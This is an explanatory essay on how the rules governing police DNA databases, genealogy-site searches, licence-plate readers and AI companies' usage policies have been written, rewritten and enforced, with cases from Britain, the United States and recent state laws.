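England and Wales opened the world's first national police DNA database in 1995. Police could sample people charged with or convicted of a recordable offence, which includes almost every crime that can carry a prison sentence. They had to destroy the sample and profile if the case ended without a conviction.

Parliament dropped that duty in 2001. Courts had just freed a man accused of rape and another convicted of murder because the matches came from profiles the police should have destroyed. From April 2004 police could also take samples on arrest, so anyone aged ten or over arrested for a recordable offence could stay in the database for life, even if never charged.

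Two people from Sheffield challenged the rule on retention. One, known as S, was 11 when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, was charged with harassment, but prosecutors dropped the case after he and his partner reconciled. British courts rejected their claims, but in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) all 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to private life. They objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" way the police kept data, regardless of the offence or the suspect's age. They noted that Scotland kept unconvicted adults' profiles only in violent or sexual cases, and for a limited time. The ruling did not stop the police taking samples on arrest.

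The government had told the court that the 2001 change helped to solve serious crimes. It said that over 8,000 profiles that the police would once have destroyed had matched DNA from crime scenes, in cases involving about 13,000 offences, including 109 murders. The judges accepted that the database was useful but pointed out that the figures did not show how many convictions had followed, or how many had depended on keeping unconvicted people's profiles indefinitely.

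The Labour government responded with a 2010 act that would have let police keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. Labour lost power before the retention rules took effect, and the coalition that followed instead passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which largely copied Scottish law. British law also uses the term "qualifying offence", but there it means a serious crime that can justify keeping an unconvicted person's profile. If someone is charged with such a crime but not convicted, police may keep the profile for three years, and a judge can add two more. If the person is not charged, police need an independent commissioner's consent to keep it. For lesser crimes, police must delete an unconvicted person's profile after searching it once against unsolved cases. In most cases they must also destroy physical samples within six months, including those from convicted people.

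Before the new rules took effect in October 2013, the government deleted 1,766,000 profiles of unconvicted adults and of children, and destroyed 7,753,000 samples. The database shrank from about 7 million profiles in March 2012 to about 5.7 million two years later. According to the Home Office's annual reports, the chance of a new crime-scene profile matching someone in the database stayed a little above 60 percent. Removing about a quarter of the database had no visible effect on this rate, its main measure of success. That does not prove that the police lost nothing, since they kept adding convicted people, and some deleted profiles might have matched later crimes.

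Parliament has since loosened the rules mainly for national security. Police can keep an unconvicted person's profile if a chief officer decides that national security requires it. A 2019 act extended each decision from two years to five. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets counter-terrorism police keep the data of people with foreign convictions indefinitely, as they already could for British ones. Convicted adults' profiles are still not deleted automatically, although in *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020) the Strasbourg court ruled against the indefinite retention of a drink-driver's data in Northern Ireland. By March 2020 the database had grown back to about 6.6 million profiles.

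### Arguments for and against wider collection

The main legal support for sampling arrestees' DNA in the United States is *Maryland v. King* (2013). Police arrested Alonzo King in 2009 for threatening people with a shotgun, and his DNA matched DNA from an unsolved 2003 rape. The Supreme Court upheld the sampling by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion treated it as a booking procedure, like fingerprinting, that helps police learn who they are holding and how dangerous that person is. Maryland's law applied only to violent crimes and burglary. The laboratory could not process a sample until a judge had found probable cause, and it had to destroy the sample if the arrestee was not convicted.

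Justice Antonin Scalia replied in his dissent that the police already knew who King was, and that the match came almost four months after his arrest. He predicted that the ruling would let the government take anyone's DNA after an arrest, "rightly or wrongly, and for whatever reason". Federal law has none of the three limits in Maryland's law, and the identification argument is a poor fit for it. According to the protesters' complaint, the FBI takes at least six months to return a result. In March 2025 an ICE lawyer wrote in an email that the "primary purpose" of the authority was to build a national database for solving crimes. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that purpose would justify sampling people who are not suspected of a crime.

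The practical case for large databases is stronger. CODIS had assisted more than 180,000 investigations by August 2012, according to the FBI's *NDIS Statistics* (2012), and over 776,000 by 2026, according to ISHI News' *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the number of profiles from known people rose from about 11 million to 26.5 million, while crime-scene profiles rose faster, from about 447,000 to 1.48 million. The increase in assisted investigations may therefore come as much from testing more evidence as from sampling more people. An assisted investigation also does not necessarily lead to an arrest.

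Most hits in Indiana concern property crime. In the Indiana State Police's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Statistics* (2026), 5,665 of the 10,512 state cases linked to a potential suspect were burglaries or thefts, 2,169 were sexual assaults and 356 were homicides. Legislators usually cite rapists and murderers when they argue for expansion. Supporters reply that a sample taken for a lesser offence can solve an earlier, more serious one, as a sample from Matthew in 2010 might have done.

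DNA testing also clears innocent people. Congress found in 2000 that tests after conviction had exonerated more than 75 people, some sentenced to death, and that in more than a dozen of those cases the evidence also led to the real offender. An exoneration needs only the prisoner's DNA and the evidence from the case. A larger database mainly helps find the real offender, which can also strengthen a prisoner's claim.

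Two economic studies suggest that having a DNA profile on file deters people from committing further crimes. Jennifer Doleac's *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017) used the start dates of state laws to compare prisoners released just before and just after their state began taking prisoners' DNA. Over five years, violent offenders with a profile were 17 percent less likely to be convicted again, and property offenders 6 percent less likely. Because a profile also makes repeat offenders easier to catch, the fall in convictions probably understates the fall in crime. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), by Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Doleac and Rasmus Landersø, studied Denmark's expansion of its database to people charged with a wider range of crimes and found that a profile cut reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent.

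Both studies cover people whom a state had charged or convicted, so they offer little evidence about the effect of profiling a six-year-old in a detention centre or a retired Canadian at a bridge. Each extension reaches people less likely to commit a serious crime, so the benefit per profile probably falls, while the cost of each test does not. The FBI had a backlog of 1.8 million samples at the end of fiscal 2024 and has asked for $23.4 million and 45 more staff for 2027.

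Partial matches can make suspects of an arrestee's relatives, who come disproportionately from the groups police arrest more often. In most states where arrestees must apply to have their profiles deleted, very few apply. Elizabeth Joh's *The Myth of Arrestee DNA Expungement* (2015) found that most states had deleted only a handful of the thousands of arrestee profiles they had collected.

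## Private rules rewritten by their owner: police searches of genealogy sites

Police who find no match in their own databases can look for a suspect's distant relatives on genealogy websites, where people upload their DNA data to find lost family. The companies that run these sites wrote the original lists of crimes that police could use the sites to investigate. They have since changed those lists and made exceptions, and they also decide whether anyone has broken the rules.

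### From crime-scene DNA to a name

Investigative genetic genealogy starts with DNA from a crime scene or an unidentified body. An ordinary police profile covers 20 places in a person's DNA, too few to reveal distant relatives, so a laboratory reads more than half a million single-letter differences spread across the DNA (Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy, *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2024 Report*, 2025). Police, or a company working for them, upload the result to a genealogy site. The site lists users who share blocks of DNA with the unknown person, and how much they share indicates how closely they are related.

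A genealogist then uses public records to trace the matches' family trees back to shared ancestors and forward to those ancestors' descendants, looking for someone of the right age and sex who could have been at the scene. Detectives usually check the lead by testing DNA from something the suspect has thrown away.

### GEDmatch's terms since 2018

Curtis Rogers and John Olson ran GEDmatch as a free site for people researching their families. In April 2018 the public learned that investigators had used it to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer and rapist in California. The next month GEDmatch changed its terms to let police upload DNA to identify a dead person or the perpetrator of a violent crime, defined as homicide or sexual assault. Users who objected could delete their accounts.

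The limit lasted less than a year. In November 2018 someone attacked a 71-year-old organist who was practising alone in a Utah church. Police asked Parabon NanoLabs, the leading company in the field, for a genealogy search, and Parabon refused because the crime was neither rape nor murder. The detective then went to GEDmatch, which offered Parabon permission after hearing "the very violent details". It did not ask its users, who had agreed to a different rule. GEDmatch's statement appears in *GEDmatch can no longer be trusted*, a post on the lawyer Judy Russell's blog, The Legal Genealogist. The search led to a 17-year-old, whose DNA police took from a milk container and a juice box before making an arrest in April 2019.

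After protests from genealogists, GEDmatch rewrote its terms on 18 May 2019. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Genealogy Database Helped Solve Dozens Of Crimes*, the new list of crimes was "murder, nonnegligent manslaughter, aggravated rape, robbery, or aggravated assault". The site had therefore answered complaints about searching for an assault suspect by adding aggravated assault to the list. (Read strictly, the new wording also left out sexual assaults short of aggravated rape.)

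The same revision closed every profile to police searches for suspects unless its owner opted in. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, the number of profiles open to such searches fell from about 1.2 million to zero, and about 20,000 users had opted in soon afterwards. The list of permitted uses was therefore longer than before but applied to only a tiny fraction of users. Rogers told Science News (*Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients’ data from police*) that he had not meant to handicap the police and hoped that answering privacy concerns would strengthen the field in the long run.

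In December 2019, Rogers and Olson sold the site to Verogen, a company that makes DNA technology for crime laboratories. In its announcement, Verogen promised to "fight any future attempts" to access the data of users who had not opted in. Earlier that year, a Florida judge had approved a warrant to search the whole database, and GEDmatch had complied. Verogen later moved police searches to a separate portal, GEDmatch PRO. The Dutch company Qiagen bought Verogen in 2023.

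| Terms | Crimes for which police could search | Profiles open to those searches |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Homicide, sexual assault | Nearly all, about 1.2 million by 2019 |
| Exception before April 2019 | One assault in Utah | The same |
| May 2019 | Murder, nonnegligent manslaughter, aggravated rape, robbery, aggravated assault | Only those whose owners opted in |
| May 2023 | The same | The same |
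| November 2024 | The same | The same |

The list of crimes has not changed since 2019, but GEDmatch's *Terms of Service and Privacy Policy* (2023) let police compare unidentified remains with the profiles of users who had opted out of police searches. In 2026, genetic genealogy identified Tiffany Bradley, a murdered teenager whom investigators had known for nearly 26 years as "Chelsea Jane Doe" (Dhandapani and Boyette, 2026, *‘A miracle’: Teen murdered nearly 26 years ago identified through genetic genealogy*). Few users may mind helping to identify the dead, but naming a victim is often the first step towards finding the killer, so a user who opts out may still help with a murder case.

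GEDmatch's *Privacy Policy* (2024) describes the portal as serving any "government agency (including law enforcement and military)", whereas the 2023 version mentioned only law enforcement. The permitted purposes stayed the same, so the addition may be meant for military laboratories that identify the war dead. The terms of service issued the same day still mention only law enforcement. Under the privacy policy, if the two documents conflict, the one that better protects users' information prevails, so a user could argue that the military has no access.

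GEDmatch's *Terms of Service* (2024) also contain an open list next to the closed one. The closed list defines violent crime "as" five named offences. A later passage says that uses of the results "include but are not limited to" police searches for the perpetrator of "a crime", with no mention of violence. It adds that there may be future uses the company cannot foresee. A court would probably treat the specific rule as binding, but the company could cite the later passage to defend wider searches.

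### FamilyTreeDNA and the companies that refuse

FamilyTreeDNA, a testing company with a database of similar size, let police search it without telling its customers. By December 2018 its terms allowed police to search for the perpetrator of a violent crime "as defined in" a section of the federal criminal code, according to The Legal Genealogist's *FTDNA database now wide open to law enforcement*. That section is part of a sentencing law for armed repeat offenders, and its definition includes burglary, arson and extortion. If the company had kept the reference, Congress might have changed what police could do with a customer's DNA by amending a law about prison sentences.

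In January 2019 BuzzFeed News revealed that the company was letting the FBI upload crime-scene profiles. Customers who objected could opt out only by giving up all matching, the main thing they had paid for. The company withdrew the terms within days. In March it published a shorter list of permitted uses, covering homicide, sexual assault, abduction and the identification of remains, and let customers opt out of police searches and still find relatives, as The Legal Genealogist's *An opt-out system for police matching* describes.

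FamilyTreeDNA's list of crimes was now narrower than the one GEDmatch would adopt two months later, as it left out robbery and aggravated assault. But police searches included FamilyTreeDNA's customers unless they opted out. Many people never change a setting, or have died since taking the test, so this default probably had far more effect than the list of crimes on how many people police could search.

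Ancestry and 23andMe, which have much larger databases, opposed all police use of their customers' data and left investigators to seek court orders. Paul Holes, a retired investigator who led the Golden State Killer team, predicted in 2019 that police would seek them. AMU Edge reports that Ancestry has since changed its terms and that the change also affects genealogists working on police cases.

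### Searches outside the rules

As in the Utah case, police searches of FamilyTreeDNA began before the company had a rule allowing them. Bennett Greenspan, the chief executive, told Forensic Magazine that his staff had found the FBI in the database and that the agents had said they would keep coming in. If the company blocked them, Greenspan recalled them saying, "we'll just subpoena you". The company gave the FBI permission instead.

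A site may not notice such searches, because a laboratory can put a crime-scene profile into the same format as a customer's. The population geneticist Graham Coop asked BuzzFeed News whether police needed to declare themselves. The rules therefore depend heavily on searchers choosing to follow them, as Parabon did in Utah when the site's owner did not.

An Idaho murder case tested what happens when police don't follow the rules for genealogy searches. Prosecutors charged Bryan Kohberger with killing four students in 2022. His lawyers complained in *Response to States Notice of Intent Not to Cross Examine Defense* (2023) that the state was withholding how genealogy had led to him, and pointed to a memorandum that required the agencies involved to follow the Justice Department's policy on genealogy searches. It later emerged that the FBI had searched MyHeritage, whose terms forbid police use.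 In February 2025 the judge refused to exclude the evidence. Kohberger pleaded guilty that July, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

### Two public rules

The Justice Department's interim policy, which took effect on 1 November 2019, allows genealogy searches to investigate unsolved homicides and sex crimes or to identify suspected homicide victims, but only after a search of the FBI's database has failed. Prosecutors may also approve a search for another violent crime that poses a "substantial and ongoing threat" to the public, Engadget (2019) reported. *New DOJ Policy Gives Genealogy Website Users Weak Privacy Protections* objects that this exception leaves too much to discretion. The policy is still more restrictive than GEDmatch's rules were in Utah, because it specifies in advance who may make an exception and on what ground.

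The department planned to issue a final policy in 2020, according to 3 News Now, but it seems never to have done so. Maryland's May 2025 report still cited the interim version, which has stayed the same mainly because the department never finished the final one.

Maryland passed a statute in 2021 by 136 votes to 1 in the House and 46 to 0 in the Senate, according to The Legal Genealogist's *And a new law on forensic DNA* (2021). The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 17-102*, covers murder, rape, felony sexual offences, attempts to commit them, and any criminal act that presents "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security". The list is closed, but its last entry has no clear limits and, unlike the Justice Department's exception, does not require a violent crime.

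Police need a court's permission before they start a genealogy search. They must swear that they do not know who committed the crime, that FBI and state DNA databases produced no match and, unless there is an ongoing threat, that they have pursued reasonable leads. They may use only sites that tell users about police searches and get their express consent. Relatives who give a DNA sample to help must agree in writing. When the case ends, a court must order the destruction of samples and genealogy data.

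The court has limited power to refuse a search, because the judge "shall authorize" it if the police certify that the case meets the criteria. Judges granted all 17 requests in 2024 and all 15 in 2025. The Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2025 Report* (2026) lists testing DNA from a drug-distribution case among the reasons for the 2025 approvals. Drug dealing is not on the list of permitted uses, so that search presumably relied on the "ongoing threat" entry. In eight of the 15 cases, investigators had pursued no leads beforehand. Some of these may have involved an ongoing threat or an unnamed victim, but the report does not give enough detail to tell.

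The statute also requires the state to license the laboratories and genealogists, but licensing has not begun because the state has never funded the board that must first review the rules.

Maryland has changed its law on police genealogy searches twice since 2021. In 2024 it exempted searches made solely to identify a dead or missing person, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). The next year a bill would have dropped the duty of police to pursue reasonable leads. Legislators kept the duty but added that police need not exhaust every lead (Maryland General Assembly, *House Bill 301*, 2025).

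The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 678* (2026) would have let police search genealogy sites using DNA profiles too incomplete for the FBI's database, if the crime was at least 15 years old. The Maryland State's Attorneys' Association (2026), police chiefs and the attorney general supported it, partly because the FBI has raised its standard since many of the older profiles were made. The public defender objected that poor samples match many innocent people and that the bill did not define which samples it would allow. The bill received a Senate hearing in March but had advanced no further when the session ended.

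Each of these proposals would have widened access, as most of GEDmatch's changes did. But the detective in the organist's case needed only to persuade the website's owner, whereas opponents could read the proposals beforehand and argue against them. In 2025 the legislature gave the police less than the original bill would have.

### What a user can enforce

Maryland's statute lets people sue for at least $5,000 if police or others wrongly collect, disclose or keep their genetic data, and unauthorised disclosure can bring five years in prison. GEDmatch's users have had less protection since the site's terms changed in November 2024. Weeks earlier, customers had filed two class actions against Verogen, one alleging unlawful disclosures to police, according to The Legal Genealogist's *New terms of use at GEDmatch* (2024). The new terms send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class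 actions, unless a user objects by post within 30 days. They generally cap damages at what the user paid in the previous year, which is nothing for most users. The company may also change the terms "at any time", and users accept any change by continuing to use the site.

A permitted-use list that its owner can rewrite tells users only what the owner intends for now. The list was still useful, because it warned users about police searches and led Parabon to turn down the Utah case. But users cannot rely on it when a detective asks for help with a terrible crime that is not on the list, because the owner who wrote the rule also decides whether to break it. The opt-in setting protected users better because it kept their profiles out of police searches for any crime unless they opted in, though the owner controls that setting too. Users who want more certainty can delete their profiles, but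 the police may still find them through their cousins' profiles.

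## Wider access under unchanged wording: licence-plate readers

Licence-plate readers have come to serve new purposes without anyone adding an entry to a list or making an exception like the one GEDmatch had to make before police could use it to investigate an assault. Police departments bought the cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, then let other departments search the records. Officers used the shared records to help immigration agents, check where schoolchildren live and look into noise complaints.

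### From a passing car to a nationwide search

A licence-plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a police car, with software that turns the picture of a plate into text and records the time, the place, and the car's type and colour. The software compares the plate with one or more hot lists and alerts an officer to any match. (Germany's Constitutional Court regards that comparison as an interference with the driver's rights even when nothing matches.) Most American systems then store the record in a searchable database, whether or not the plate was on a list. Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that dominates the market, typically keeps it for 30 days.

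An officer who does not know a car's plate can search Flock's records by colour, make or details such as a roof rack, bumper sticker or broken window, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights. The software can reportedly also find cars that often appear near one another, or list the cars that visited several places of interest.

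Each agency decides who else may search its cameras. It can share with nobody, agencies it names, agencies in its state or within a set distance, or agencies nationwide. Shops and neighbourhood associations can also share their images with the police, as Home Depot and Lowe's do, though Flock says private customers cannot search police cameras.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that no specific federal law governs police use of plate readers. The note, from September, also reports that contributors to an advocacy organisation's map had marked over 137,000 cameras across the United States, more than 80 percent of them Flock's. Flock's own count is over 120,000, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), so the map is probably not far off. About 22 percent of all police departments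 use plate readers, including every department that serves more than a million people.

### What the search logs showed

Flock makes officers type a reason for each search and keeps a log. An agency can download a monthly report of outside searches of its cameras. Each entry gives the searcher, the plate, the period covered, the number of networks searched and the reason, but not what the search found. A nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every network it reaches, so one small city's log can show searches by police all over the country.

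Researchers who asked to stay anonymous obtained such a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. In May 2025 they shared it with 404 Media, whose report *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agents or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is the ICE division that handles deportations). ICE had no contract with Flock. Illinois law forbids using plate-reader data for immigration enforcement, as Reason pointed out, but the officers who searched the data worked all over the country.

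In Texas, the purpose of the searches changed quickly. The Barbed Wire, a Texas news site, found that Texas agencies ran 91 searches for federal immigration or homeland security agencies in 2024. Nearly 70 percent were for Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE that also pursues crimes such as trafficking. In the first months of 2025 they ran 216, and more than 83 percent listed immigration itself as the reason. Dallas police made 17 searches marked "ICE+ERO" that year. When asked about them, a spokesperson said the department "does not enforce immigration laws".

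These counts are a minimum. The Danville log omits searches that did not include Danville's cameras, and it records only what officers chose to type. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. About a fifth of the searches were logged with a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect". However, a log entry does not show that the search led to an arrest or deportation.

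Federal agents also searched local networks directly. The Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies in their state and found that at least eight had given the Border Patrol access to their cameras. At least ten more had not explicitly authorised access, yet Border Patrol searches appeared in their logs. Renton's police department listed 91 organisations whose networks it could search, but its officers had run searches across as many as 6,511. The researchers could not tell whether the ten departments had turned on nationwide sharing without understanding what it did, or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access in some other way.

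Flock said it had been running a pilot with the border agency and admitted that it had "communicated poorly". According to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, one police department did not know it was sharing data with the agency. Flock paused its federal pilots in August 2025 and put federal agencies in a separate category excluded from nationwide sharing.

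Those changes closed the direct route but left open the indirect one, through state and local police. In January 2026 Florida's wildlife officers were searching more than 5,000 camera networks for reasons that included "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. ICE has cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). In August, S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, documented ICE-related searches by police in Nassau County and three other places in the state.

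### A hot list that ICE fills

An officer has to start a search, but a hot list produces alerts automatically. Many departments use lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which sorts plates into categories such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. In June 2026 EFF reported that one category, "Immigration Violator", contains only records that ICE has entered. They include plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE officers issue without a judge. The category also covers people deported for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes, so an alert may concern a dangerous criminal or someone who overstayed a visa.

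Departments choose categories from a drop-down menu in Flock's settings. The police in Sparks, Nevada, list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on their public web page, but according to records, they had the ICE category switched on. Flock says ICE does not receive the alerts directly, though a local officer may pass them on or stop the car. By June, 13 agencies had answered EFF's requests for their settings. Some had selected the ICE category and others had not. The police in Akron, Ohio, and Abington, Massachusetts, refused to release the information.

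When a department uses this hot list, ICE in effect sets part of the department's permitted-use list, and no local official has to approve the plates that ICE adds. A department can leave or rejoin the category with one click.

### School places, loud music and new functions

Immigration has drawn most of the attention, but officers also use the cameras for much smaller matters. In May 2026 EFF reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of their searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. The district defended the searches, saying its schools are sought after and attract residency fraud. Officers in several states gave background checks on job applicants as a reason for searching, and 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints. More than 50 agencies searched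 in connection with protests, though a few of the officers involved were investigating threats against the protesters.

Flock's product has also grown. The ACLU of Maine, a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the company's plans to let police request live feeds or 15-second clips and search footage with ordinary phrases, and to link plate records to information from data brokers. Flock is also rolling out drones. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock's customers now include prisons, parks and places of worship. Willamette Week's *Flock Congratulates Oregon for Not Restricting Its Operations Too Much* (2026) reports that Motorola, Flock's main competitor, also records a car's make, model and dents. A town that approved "licence-plate readers" a few years ago may therefore now have much more than it approved.

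### Results and safeguards

Police value plate readers because an alert can lead them to a stolen car or a missing person within minutes, and a search can help them identify a suspect from a witness's description of a car. There is much less evidence on how often this happens. The Washington researchers call the technology's effectiveness disputed, citing three studies by others and contrasting them with an analysis by Flock's own representatives that found it very effective. A department can count the stolen cars it recovers after alerts, but it cannot easily tell how many it would have found anyway, and the search logs omit results.

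Defenders also argue that nobody has much privacy on a public road. A former police chief of Ridgeland, Mississippi, compared the cameras to an officer writing down plates in a notepad. EFF replied that Ridgeland has more than 50 cameras, about one for every 500 residents, and can search tens of thousands more. The comparison holds for one camera on one day, but a network of cameras can show where a car has been for a month, which an officer with a notepad could not do.

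Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026) describes software filters that keep an agency's cameras out of searches whose stated purpose is immigration enforcement or reproductive care. The immigration filter was on in eight states in February, and any agency elsewhere can turn it on. Officers now choose an offence type from structured fields, and administrators have better tools for reviewing logs. The company says it is the only major plate-reader firm without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security. In response to the 2025 logs, its chief executive said that sharing is "a local decision".

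The filters' weakness is that they depend on what officers enter. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow has seen reasons such as "hehehe" and "LOL". An officer helping ICE can still pick a crime from the offence menu, although having to do so may make the lie more deliberate. The filters probably do stop officers who have no reason to hide what they are doing, and most of the searches in the Danville log were of that kind.

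Some officers have used the system to stalk people. Police forces have disciplined or dismissed dozens for personal searches, and some have been arrested. Flock presents the arrests as proof that its auditing works. The ACLU of South Dakota's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* replies that nobody knows whether the auditing tools catch 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent, and asks for an independent evaluation. According to the Washington researchers, Flock was the only major plate-reader company refusing to let outside analysts test its devices as of October 2025. Austin, Berkeley, Syracuse and other cities have cancelled or suspended their contracts.

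### The state laws of 2026

At least 23 states had regulated plate readers before Washington did so in March 2026, according to Government Technology. Oregon passed its law a day after Washington's governor signed, and New Mexico's took effect in July. The Arizona Senate produced a bill with much looser wording. The table compares these four texts with the ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), a template for legislators.

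| Text | Form | Crimes covered | Deletion of ordinary records | Agencies from other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 6002 | Closed list | Felonies and gross misdemeanours | 21 days | Only as a court case requires |
| Oregon SB 1516 | Closed list | Any state crime, and lesser violations except traffic ones | 30 days | Only data relevant to a listed purpose |
| New Mexico SB 40 | No list of uses, but a ban on sharing for certain purposes | Not limited | No limit | After a written promise |
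| Arizona SB 1111 (Senate version) | "Only", with a key term defined by "includes" | Any criminal investigation | No limit | Verified agencies, with a logged reason |
| ACLU model bill | Closed list | Felonies | 48 hours | With a warrant or court order |

New Hampshire, where police must delete most records within minutes, is stricter on retention than any of these.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) responds closely to the findings from the logs. It bans the use of plate readers except for listed purposes, and separately bans their use for immigration enforcement, protected health care and the tracking of protected speech. Agencies may not collect plate data at schools, clinics, courts, places of worship or food banks, and must record the offence and case number behind each search. Flock and its competitors may not change sharing settings without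 the agency's knowledge or consent, and an officer who deliberately searches for an unlisted purpose commits a crime. In *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington?* (2026), Flock Safety interprets the bill as allowing most criminal investigations to continue.

Washington also deals better with borrowed hot lists than Oregon does. Its law names five databases that police may check plates against, and the only FBI list among them covers kidnappings and missing persons. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) lets police check plates against every database of the National Crime Information Center, which would include ICE's category. Oregon's sanctuary laws, which the act refers to, should stop police from acting on an alert from that category, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by naming the permitted categories. The ACLU's model defines a hot list as plates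 relevant to a criminal or missing-person case, so a civil immigration record would not qualify, no matter who entered it.

Oregon's definition of a plate reader is better suited to covering new functions than Washington's. It covers software that reads "license plates or other vehicle characteristics", while Washington's covers systems that convert images of plates. A camera that tracked cars only by their dents and stickers might fall outside Washington's law.

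The New Mexico Legislature's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act* regulates how licence-plate data is shared but does not restrict how police use their own cameras. Operators of readers, including private businesses, may not share data if they have a "reasonable belief" that someone may use it for immigration enforcement, to investigate protected health care, or to punish protected speech. Out-of-state agencies must first promise in writing not to use the data for these purposes. New Mexico can hold a dishonest agency to that promise, but the promise may also make it harder to show that whoever shared the data had reason to suspect misuse. The act would not stop a New Mexico school district from having police use their cameras to check where pupils live.

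### One search under two texts

Suppose ICE asks a local officer to find the car of a man named in a civil immigration warrant. Trying that search under Oregon's law and under the Arizona Senate's *Senate Bill 1111* (2026) shows the difference between closed and open wording.

In Oregon the officer must refuse, because the entry on warrants covers a "criminal warrant for arrest", and a federal one must come from a judge. An ICE officer signed this warrant, and it concerns no crime. None of the other entries mentions immigration, and the list permits only the uses it names.

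In Arizona the officer could argue that helping ICE is permitted. The bill limits police use of readers to four purposes, but the first is "legitimate and official law enforcement purposes". This term "includes" gathering information on "active warrants", and the bill does not say that the warrants must be criminal. A defence lawyer could reply that the nearby examples, such as stolen vehicles and human trafficking, mostly concern crime, so the warrants should too. Even if a court agreed, the officer could argue that "includes" introduces examples rather than a full list, and that helping ICE is an official purpose of its own. The officer would also need a criminal case number or an incident number, but a department could probably assign an incident number to ICE's request.

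If someone steals a drill from a shop and drives off in a grey van, both texts allow police to search the plate records, because Oregon's covers any state crime and Arizona's any criminal investigation. Once 48 hours have passed since the report, the Arizona bill requires a judge's warrant or a subpoena from a city, county or state attorney, with exceptions for emergencies and some serious crimes. An Oregon officer could search without either for as long as the record exists. The Arizona text allows searches for more purposes but restricts them more over time, so neither text is more protective in every respect.

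The ACLU's model bill would forbid the search for the van unless the theft were a felony, and Washington would allow it only if the state grades the theft as at least a gross misdemeanour. Even a felony threshold can allow searches over small matters. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, defended 35 searches about school residency by pointing out that a false statement on the form may be a felony. The ACLU's own list also lets police use readers to look for uninsured cars and cars that have missed an inspection.

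### Whether officers follow the lists

Closed wording alone has not been enough. California bars sharing plate data across state lines, Virginia limits searches to certain criminal matters, and Illinois requires outside agencies to promise not to use its data for immigration or abortion cases. The Washington researchers concluded from other studies that police regularly violate all three laws.

Oregon's law has further gaps. A department with an existing contract may keep using it until it expires, although the list of permitted uses applies at once. Flock and its competitors must encrypt the data "end-to-end", but the law does not define the term. People whose data a company misuses can sue it, at their own expense. Ky Fireside, an activist who helped the legislature prepare the law, doubted that many people could afford to sue (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of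 license plate readers*).

Fireside said that members of the public had found every misuse it knew of, through records requests and the companies' transparency pages, and that internal investigators had found none. Danville's log became public in the same way. Oregon now requires a monthly audit of each system that lists the stated purpose of every search, and police must publish the audit within two days of receiving it. Washington requires agencies to keep their search logs for two years. By December 2027, they must also begin reporting how many stolen cars their readers found and how many arrests and prosecutions resulted.

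## How AI companies have rewritten their public usage policies

The usage policies that AI companies publish for their customers mostly list banned uses, whereas the lists that govern wiretaps and DNA databases name permitted ones. A customer may use a chatbot for anything the policy does not ban, so the permitted uses of an AI model grow when a company deletes or narrows a ban, and shrink when it adds one.

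Open-ended wording makes a ban stricter, although it loosens a permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its bans with "This includes", so it can cut off a customer for conduct the policy does not name.

### Whom the rules bind and how companies enforce them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, covers anyone who submits inputs to its models, including users of the Claude app, developers, customers of cloud providers, and the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude. The rules bind them by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the policy, and people accept the terms by using the service. Resellers pass the rules on, and Thomson Reuters has posted a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* on its website.

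The contract is between the company and its customer, so a person whom a customer tracks with Claude probably cannot enforce the ban on tracking. Maryland's genealogy statute, by contrast, lets people sue over misuse of their genetic data.

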